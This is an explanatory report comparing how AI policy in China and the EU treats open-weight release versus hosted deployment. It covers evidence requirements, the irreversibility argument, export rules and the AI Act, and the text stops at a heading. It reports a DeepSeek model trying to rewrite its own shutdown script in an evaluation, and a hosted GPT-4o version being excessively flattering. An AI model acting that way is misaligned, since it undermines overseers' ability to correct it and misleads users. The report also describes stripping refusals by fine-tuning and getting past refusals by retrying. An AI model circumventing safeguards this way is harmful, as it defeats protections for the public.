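# How AI policy treats open-weight release and hosted deployment when it asks for evidence before release

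## Deployment modes, evidence requirements and the irreversibility argument

A company that has trained an AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish the model for anyone to download. Since 2019, lawmakers, government reviewers, advisory bodies and developers have argued over what evidence about a model's safety a developer should have to provide before doing either. Many of them think publication requires stronger evidence because a developer can't take back a published model. However, many rules are stricter for hosted models than for downloadable ones.

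### Hosted, downloadable and open source

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. In hosted deployment, the provider keeps the weights on machines it controls, and users reach the model through a website or an API (an interface for other programs). Open-weight release means publishing the weights for download. The same model can be offered both ways, and once its weights are public, any company with enough hardware can host it too. Each such company controls only the service it runs.

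People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes under standard licences that give broad rights to use, change and pass on the code. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that open-weight models often come with custom licences, which may limit commercial use, cap the volume of use, or forbid using the model to train a competitor. Most developers also withhold the training data and code, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the narrower term "open-weight" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The licence makes little difference to the risk of misuse, since a criminal will ignore it, but it can matter a great deal in law because an exemption may depend on the licence as well as on whether the weights are public.

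Some deployment modes fall between hosted deployment and open-weight release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A fine-tuning API falls somewhere in the middle, because customers retrain a model on their own data without receiving the weights. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that fine-tuning APIs carry more risk of misuse than ordinary API access but less than publishing the weights, because the provider can still monitor usage and revoke access.

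### Control after release

A host can monitor what users do, patch the model, suspend an account or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later in 2025 and which users were downloading more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone install it.

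A publisher can still stop offering the file, and platforms such as Hugging Face can take copies down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Motivated ones find a copy elsewhere. For example, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually pulled it, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that copies still circulate.

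Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model's weights are published. A filter that screens requests or answers runs separately from the model, so a downloader can leave it out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but fine-tuning removes them. According to Casper and colleagues, state-of-the-art tamper-resistant training withstands several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning when people other than its inventors attack it. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that in its joint research this method resisted adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. A model trained this way can still use dangerous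 text that a user gives it.

The contrast between open-weight release and hosted deployment depends on the host keeping its weights secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would also lack any precautions a developer might have taken before publishing them deliberately.

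### What a rule can require

Capability tests measure how well a model can perform dangerous tasks. One UK AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Safeguard tests measure whether refusals and filters still work when a user tries to get round them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and that testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

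For a hosted model, those two kinds of test provide much of the needed evidence, because evaluators can examine the system as the provider will run it. For published weights, they establish only a lower bound on the worst case. An adversarial fine-tuning test, in which evaluators train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it and then measure again, gets closer to the upper bound. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the method as necessary for any worst-case assessment of open weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a published test of this kind from before release, though Thinking Machines has since reported one for its model Inkling.

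Outside review can range from reading the developer's own report to a full-access audit, in which the auditors get the weights and may modify them. UK AISI's researchers rank full-access audits and curation of training data as the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

Unlike the other items on the list, monitoring produces evidence only after release. A host can use its usage logs, while a publisher of weights must rely on indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or altered copies that surface on public platforms. Staged release partly solves the timing problem because the developer hosts the model first, monitors its use, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports doing so.

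Before open release, a rule can require more of this evidence than it does before hosting, the same amount, less, or none. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy requires more. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company must test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its own service, and it may not publish the weights of models in the top capability tier without documented evidence of a safety margin. Cooley notes that many legal frameworks do not distinguish between the two modes. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, and press reports suggest that the White House's voluntary review guidelines do not cover open weights.

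The text of a rule is a poor guide to what it demands in practice. Suppose a law requires every developer to know its customers, block harmful requests and cut off abusers. The wording is the same for hosted and open-weight models, but a host can comply with ordinary account controls, while a publisher of weights cannot comply at all. The law therefore amounts to a ban on publishing weights if a regulator enforces it literally, and to an exemption if the regulator excuses what is impossible. Tse and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted an earlier risk framework to open weights. That framework's measures for models of intermediate risk relied on customer checks, restrictions on API content and oversight of deployment, all of which assume that users reach the model through the developer.

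The discrepancy can also favour the publisher. If a rule requires tests of the model "as released", a publisher can pass by testing it with its refusals intact, even though users may remove them within a day of release. A duty on whoever operates a public service may also not apply to a developer that only uploads files.

### The irreversibility argument

The case for asking more of open release is at bottom a comparison of expected gain and loss. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, and p the chance that it has a dangerous capability which testing missed. If it does, misuse causes harm h per month for T months, until the exposure ends. Some of that harm would have happened anyway, with other models and tools, so let m be the share that the release itself adds. The expected loss is p × m × h × T, and release is worthwhile when

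p < B / (m × h × T)

In this invented example, B = 1, h = 10 and m = 1. A host that discovers the problem and withdraws the model after 2 months has T = 2 and can tolerate a p of up to 1/20, or 5%. With published weights, the exposure might last 36 months, until the model is obsolete, and the tolerable p drops to 1/360, or about 0.28%. If similar models are already available, so that m falls to 0.1, the tolerable p for open release rises to about 2.8%.

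Lowering p requires better evidence, and we can calculate how much better. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and has a test that always clears a harmless model but sometimes misses a dangerous one.

| Release | m | T (months) | Highest tolerable p | Highest tolerable miss rate of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, withdrawn on discovery | 1 | 2 | 5% | 47% |
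| Open-weight | 1 | 36 | 0.28% | 2.5% |
| Open-weight, similar models available | 0.1 | 36 | 2.8% | 26% |

A test only slightly better than chance is enough for the hosted model, but the open-weight model requires a test that catches 39 out of 40 dangerous models.

Those who want stricter rules for open weights point to T in the formula, while their opponents point to m, the marginal risk, which later became a test in US government policy. Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal web-publishing project and defends open weights, concedes in *Responsibility follows control* that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restriction. But before a government blocks a release, he wants clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than send users to another country's model. Both conditions concern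 m. Thinking Machines made the same kind of argument when it concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already in circulation.

A low m relaxes the requirement for both modes, until at some point even the open release passes with little testing, but it does not close the gap between them. If m falls to 0.1 for the hosted model as well, the tolerable p there rises to 50%, and the ratio between the modes is still 18 to 1.

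Much also depends on which models count as similar. If the only similar models are hosted behind filters and account checks, a downloadable version adds a great deal. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. A developer that published a frontier model could therefore argue that its release adds harm only until other open models catch up. With m at 1, the tolerable p in the invented example is 2.5% if T is 4 months and 1.4% if T is 7 months. The estimate may not hold for newer models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later joint British and American evaluation that found the best open-weight model well behind on offensive cyber tasks.

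The most important thing the formula leaves out is the value of waiting. A hosted model can become an open one later, but not the reverse. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping an irreversible decision open has value while information is still coming in, and to Dixit and Pindyck's general theory of 1994. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) puts it in business terms, saying that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected value before it commits irreversibly.

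In the same invented example, p = 0.2% is low enough for open release to pass. Publishing at once brings a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 0.72, for a net gain of 0.28. Suppose the developer instead hosts the model for two months first, and that this would expose a dangerous capability half the time. The expected loss falls to 0.40 (0.04 during hosting and 0.36 afterwards), and the net gain rises to 0.60, minus any benefit lost to the delay. So although the formula approves publishing at once, hosting first is the better choice unless the delay destroys about a third of the benefit.

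*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) models the trade-off between learning by deployment, which risks irreversibly scaling up something dangerous, and learning by waiting, which postpones the gains. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cautions that an option has value only if a real decision follows. A hosted trial would protect nobody if the weights were released regardless of the results. Thinking Machines, which favours such stages, says it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving from one to the next.

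Using the same B and h for both modes is also a simplification. A host's filters reduce h even before the host withdraws anything, which widens the gap between the thresholds. But published weights have benefits that hosting cannot provide, including private use, safety research that needs the weights themselves, and a model that no provider can change or discontinue. That last benefit is an advantage of irreversibility. The two thresholds in the example would be equal if open release were worth 18 times as much as hosting.

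The formula also does not show who benefits and who is harmed. A developer may collect much of B while strangers bear most of h, which is why Koh studies regulation rather than leaving the choice to the firm. The formula also treats each release alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up over successive releases. A marginal test is prone to this because every model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. Replacing the invented numbers with real ones is harder still. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA judged marginal risks and benefits extremely difficult to quantify, even with perfect predictions of what future models will be able to do.

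## China from 2023: security assessments attached to public services

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. They require the companies behind many chatbots to carry out a security assessment. But this requirement applies only to services offered to the Chinese public, and a laboratory that just publishes weights does not obviously offer such a service.

### Whom the Interim Measures cover

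The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The Measures therefore don't cover a laboratory that trains and tests a model internally, a bank that runs one for its own staff, or a service open only to users abroad.

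Article 22 defines a provider as whoever offers the service, including through an API, regardless of who trained the model. Providers must use lawfully sourced data and base models, label generated images and video, handle complaints, and act against illegal output and the users who seek it. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

Article 17 adds the evidence requirement. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state under an earlier regulation on recommendation systems. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but a general chatbot open to everyone in China easily fits it. Article 17 sets no deadline and leaves the assessment procedure to other state provisions.

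### What a public service has to show

The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it. It mainly targets services that fall under Article 17, and regulators can use it when handling filings.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as pornography and incitement to subvert the state, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their rights to privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

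The provider tests for these risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31, and a separate bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse. It also needs at least 500 questions the model should answer, including some about China's political system, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so that a provider can't pass by making the model refuse every political question. The provider must update the questions at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for screening, which it updates weekly.

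| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers, by keyword or classifier | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
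| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The provider must also sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on data sources are in the body of the standard, while the other numbers have less force because they are in an appendix marked "for reference". A sales listing classes the whole standard as recommended. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how hard Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models. Still, companies preparing a filing have reason to follow the standard because it supports the filing process.

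A model can still pass if up to 100 of its answers to a sample of 1,000 questions contain a listed risk and if it answers up to 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused.

Such a pass provides some evidence about the same model as a download, because the standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly out of the model, before any other processing. The 90% rate therefore describes the model without an output filter, which is closer to what a downloader gets than the finished chatbot is.

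However, none of the tests involves fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals, and the list of 31 risks does not explicitly include the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The minimum numbers of questions per risk add up to 1,130, of which 850 concern socialist values and discrimination. Extending this assessment to open-weight release would supply little of the evidence needed under the irreversibility argument.

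### One model, two paths

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model, posts the weights on a public platform, and later offers the Chinese public a chatbot built on the same model. Read literally, the Measures impose the following duties at each step.

| Step | Duty under the Interim Measures |
|---|---|
| The laboratory trains and tests the model internally | None |
| It posts the weights for download | None from the posting itself |
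| It opens a chatbot or API to the mainland public | The general duties of a provider, including those on training data |
| The service can shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing |
| The service runs | Stopping illegal output, correcting the model, acting against abusive users, reporting to the authorities |
| Another company opens a service to the mainland public with the downloaded weights | The same duties as above, on that company |
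| A company abroad uses the weights to serve users abroad | None |

The second row depends on a reading of Article 22, which covers services provided through programmable interfaces "and other means". A regulator could argue that "other means" includes downloads. That reading would be strained, because a file of weights generates no content until somebody runs it, and Article 2 expressly excludes development without a public service.

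The duties on training data apply to providers, so a laboratory that only publishes weights does not have to meet them. If it also opens a chatbot, it has to account for how it trained the model, even if it finished the training earlier. Many laboratories do both, including DeepSeek, which offers its models through its own website and API and as downloads. A Chinese open-weight model may therefore have gone through an assessment for its domestic chatbot, but the Measures do not require the laboratory to wait for the result before it posts the weights.

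If a cloud company in Shanghai downloads the weights and opens its own chatbot to the public, the company is the provider and must complete the assessment and filing. The Measures do not make the Hangzhou laboratory responsible for that service. The company can run the question banks itself, but the training-data checks are harder because they require samples and collection records that only the laboratory has. The standard makes no exception for this case and only recommends that a service disclose information about the foundation model it uses. Presumably the company must get the records from the laboratory or persuade the regulator to do without them.

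The standard covers models that run on a user's own device, but its requirements depend on continued contact between the device and the provider. Users must activate the service through official channels, and the provider must screen output, keep safety logs and push security updates when the device goes online. These requirements suit a phone assistant, but someone who downloads open weights can run them on a machine that never contacts the developer.

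These rules make sense if the main concern is what people in China read and write. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI regulations so far. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that open weights threaten that control less than one might think. People in China face several identity checks and surveillance online, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A dissident who managed to run one would still have to reach an audience over monitored platforms. This reasoning does not address the risk of foreign criminals using a Chinese model to write malware.

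### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open weights. The two bodies were TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. The framework raises concerns that a flaw in an open base model will spread to everything built on it, and that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

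Their remedy is only a call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It addresses the first worry but does nothing about criminals who fine-tune a model. Elsewhere, the Framework recommends that developers keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This recommendation covers AI generally, but it is more useful for open release because fine-tuning does not easily undo the precaution.

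The Framework is not binding, but it may still matter because Chinese agencies tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

### Export rules and the release of weights in 2026

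By mid-2026 it was unclear whether Beijing would let its laboratories keep publishing their best models. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said officials had discussed new export limits at meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The same day, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quoted policy analysts who warned that a regulatory shift might be imminent.

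Later that month President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals with openness, though some observers took the speech as settling the matter. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, so its officials evidently did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to trigger a clampdown than domestic dissent.

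On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed in *Announcement No. 48 of 2026* to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Caixin's *China restricts or bans the export of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Training data can also bring a model of any size under the rules. *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that the draft would ban the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data and restrict the export of those trained on "important" data.

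For the first time in these rules, publishing weights carries a formal duty that hosting does not. In *The Commerce Ministry explains the revision of the export catalogue* (2026), the Xinhua reporters Xie and Huang set out how the ministry would treat each way of reaching foreign users:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not a technology export |
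| Weights installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Technology export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights installed locally elsewhere abroad | Technology export under the ordinary rules |
| Weights published for download | Technology export, with an automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Outside the rules |

Under an automatic licence, as the ministry describes it, a company can in most cases export as soon as it has declared what it is exporting. Publishing a restricted model to the whole world would therefore take less paperwork than installing it in one foreign customer's data centre. Once the weights are public, the export rules no longer apply to them. This easier treatment conflicts with the irreversibility argument. It also seems inconsistent with one of the ministry's stated aims, reported in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry spokesperson answers questions on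 the export catalogue* (2026), which is to prevent loss of control over technology and its improper spread. The ministry justifies the treatment as support for an open-source ecosystem.

The easier treatment has limits. Companies cannot export technology in the banned class, which would presumably rule out publishing a model trained on core data. The proposed bans also include AI-driven generation of malicious code. If officials applied that ban to general models with strong hacking capabilities, it would restrict open release based on capability.

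One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the ministries issue the revised catalogue, exporters of the listed technologies must register before exporting, and they judge for themselves whether a technology is listed. According to the announcement, the registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, and the technology's intended use and value. These details suit a sale between two companies, but a public download has no single recipient or destination. The required information listed in the announcement does not include capability tests or safeguard results. Yuyuan Tantian reported that by 23 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed their open releases and overseas licensing.

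DeepSeek has since gone further than these rules require. A policy it published on 3 December 2026 requires a separate decision to release a model's weights, even if the hosted service has been approved. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. About a week before the policy was published, Concordia AI released an evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off.

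## The EU AI Act, 2021–2024: an open-source exemption that stops at systemic risk

China's rules center on services offered to the public, whereas the EU's AI Act places many of its duties on whoever supplies the model, including laboratories that only publish weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some of these duties, but this mostly reduces paperwork, and the exemption doesn't cover models for which the Act requires safety tests.

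### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, sorting AI systems by their intended purpose. A tool for screening job applicants would count as high-risk, while a spam filter would not. This left no obvious place for a model with many uses, like the one behind ChatGPT. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), such models changed the core of the approach. European Sources Online dates the position of the Council, which represents the national governments, to 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023.

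Late that year the negotiations stalled over "foundation models", Parliament's term for large models that other products build on. Agence Europe reported that Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted stricter rules for the most powerful ones. France, Germany and Italy wanted a code of conduct instead, with no European sanctions at first. The dispute reflected a disagreement over what the law should regulate. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that some thought the law should apply only to finished products, while others wanted it to cover the whole production chain.

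The Mozilla Foundation suggested a compromise in which all developers would have tiered duties, but a small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open-source model could apply to have some of them waived. Mozilla argued that open models are easier to audit and that such organisations may be unable to afford the same compliance costs as the largest firms.

On 7 December 2023, during the final talks, Reuters' *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (2023) described a leaked text that might spare open-source models from strict rules. The same day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that negotiators had also agreed to automatically classify models trained with very large amounts of computing power as "systemic". The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like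 approach* (2023) called it a mix of the two institutions' positions. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024.

The exemption in the final text is more generous than Mozilla's proposal in one way, because developers of any size can use it without applying. *Taxonomy to Regulation* argues that including general-purpose models in the law was an achievement, but that the exemption and the high threshold for the systemic category diminish that achievement. It also argues that open models are risky because anyone can get hold of them.

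### Open-source systems

The Act treats AI systems, such as chatbots, separately from the models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned under Article 5, or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls this exception surprisingly limited. Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output as AI-made, so the Act still covers an open-source image generator. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that such marking is hard to enforce when the rule applies to the model itself, because people who download the weights can often remove the watermark.

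Article 25(4) requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, restated the paragraph, which exempts open-source tools and components but expressly excludes general-purpose models from that exemption. Read literally, the paragraph would require a laboratory to have a written agreement with every company that downloads its weights and builds a high-risk product on them. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

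The Omnibus also added to Article 5 a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers both systems made for that purpose and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without "significant technical modification". Both hosted and open-source systems therefore need safeguards before release, although it is unclear whether fine-tuning a model to stop refusing counts as significant modification.

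The law's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) call for corrective measures after release that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. A provider that keeps control through a platform or website might also have to follow up cases of misuse. Here lawmakers did take the deployment mode into account, excusing publishers from corrections they cannot make.

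### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A company therefore places a model on the market whether it offers the weights as a free download or sells access through an API. A volunteer who posts weights with no commercial purpose may fall outside this definition.

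Article 53(1) gives the providers of these models four duties:

- (a) keep technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results, for regulators who ask for it;
- (b) give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a summary of the content used for training.

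Article 53(2) lifts duties (a) and (b) for a model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, if the provider also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Recital 102 explains that publishing all this already makes a model highly transparent. Duties (c) and (d) remain because, according to Recital 104, a published model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer respected copyright.

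The licence condition excludes some models whose weights anyone can download. Recital 102 allows a licence to require credit and comparable terms for redistribution. The custom licences that Cooley describes, which may limit commercial use or cap its volume, would seem to fail the condition because they restrict usage. Their publishers would then have to meet (a) and (b), as a host does.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* finds the definition of "free and open-source" ambiguous. It argues that if a strict reading required developers to release their training data, most current open-weight models would lose the exemption and face the full duties of the systemic-risk class, which might stifle their release. This argument goes too far, because Article 53(2) lists what a provider must publish and training data is not on the list. The explanation in Recital 104 would also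 make little sense if every exempt developer had already released its data. Nor does losing the exemption put a model in the systemic-risk class, which has separate criteria. The model's provider would have to supply more documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

That last requirement, in Article 54, is that a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative established in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers regulators' requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 54(6) waives the requirement for open-source models on the same conditions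 as Article 53(2), again only below the systemic-risk class.

### The systemic-risk class

Systemic-risk models are the most capable general-purpose models, and their providers have extra safety duties. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

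By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

This model falls just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would take 1.08 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so the presumption would apply. The calculation is the same whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

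Deployment mode could matter more when the Commission itself designates a model. The Commission lists the model's evaluated capabilities, number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The user criterion is easier to apply to hosted models because a host knows how many users it has. A publisher of open weights sees only downloads, and one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Other considerations are more relevant to open weights. Recital 110 lists release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails among the influences on systemic risk, although a recital only guides the reading of a law and imposes no duty.

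Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after the provider learns that it will. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

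Under Recital 104, an open licence is not sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations. A developer whose open-weight model trails the frontier might have a better argument against that classification, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A marginal-risk argument, that the release adds little because similar models are already available, would be harder to make because Article 52 concerns the model's own characteristics.

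Article 55 adds four duties for models classed as posing systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to Recital 114, the provider should evaluate the model as necessary, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The tests may be internal or external. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55.

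### The four cases compared

The table sets out the duties by deployment mode and class. "Open" means an open-weight release that meets the conditions of Article 53(2).

| Duty | Hosted, below the class | Open, below the class | Hosted, systemic-risk | Open, systemic-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
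| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers from outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
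| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Below the systemic-risk class, these articles do not require a safety test for either open-weight release or hosted deployment, so there is no test for the open-source exemption to waive. A host must document its testing process and results, but Article 53 does not require it to test whether the model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

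Because it exempts open models without systemic risk, the Act requires somewhat less evidence before their release than before hosting. If a host has tested for dangerous capabilities, a regulator can ask for the results, but an exempt publisher does not have to keep such a record. Outsiders can provide some of the missing evidence by testing the published weights, but by then the developer can no longer take the model back.

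The absence of a required test matters most for small models with dangerous specialised skills. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that regulators do not seem able to place ESM3, a biology model, in the systemic-risk class under the current rules. The paper attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and a narrow reading in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. If the paper is right, Article 55 does not require ESM3's provider to assess whether the model makes biological weapons easier to develop, whether it releases the weights or hosts the model.

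### Early notice of an open release

Lawmakers came closest to the irreversibility argument in Recital 112, which explains the duty to notify. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate the release and lets the provider start discussions with the office. The recital calls this information "especially important" for models planned for open-source release, because the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release.

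Lawmakers accepted in the recital that complying with the Act may be harder after open release. This is a narrower concern than the harm a published model might do for as long as people keep using it. They also drew only a modest conclusion from it. The two-week deadline in Article 52 is the same for open release and hosted deployment, and the Act does not require extra tests before open release, a waiting period after the notice, or the Commission's approval.

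Early notice still has some value. If a developer notifies the Commission while planning a training run, officials may have months to ask about safeguards before anyone can download the model. Since August 2026 they have also had enforcement powers to back up their questions. But this helps only if officials use the time, and a developer that has met its duties does not have to wait for them to finish.

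The Act also has no separate check for when a company publishes the weights of a model it already hosts. Placing a model on the market means making it available for the *first* time. If a company hosts a systemic-risk model in January and publishes the weights in June, it placed the model on the market in January, and the evaluation that Recital 114 emphasises was due then. The company must continue to assess and mitigate risks, and a plan to publish the weights would be an obvious reason for a new assessment, but Article 55 doesn't single out publication, even though the company can't reverse it.

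### Whether the Act is stricter on open weights

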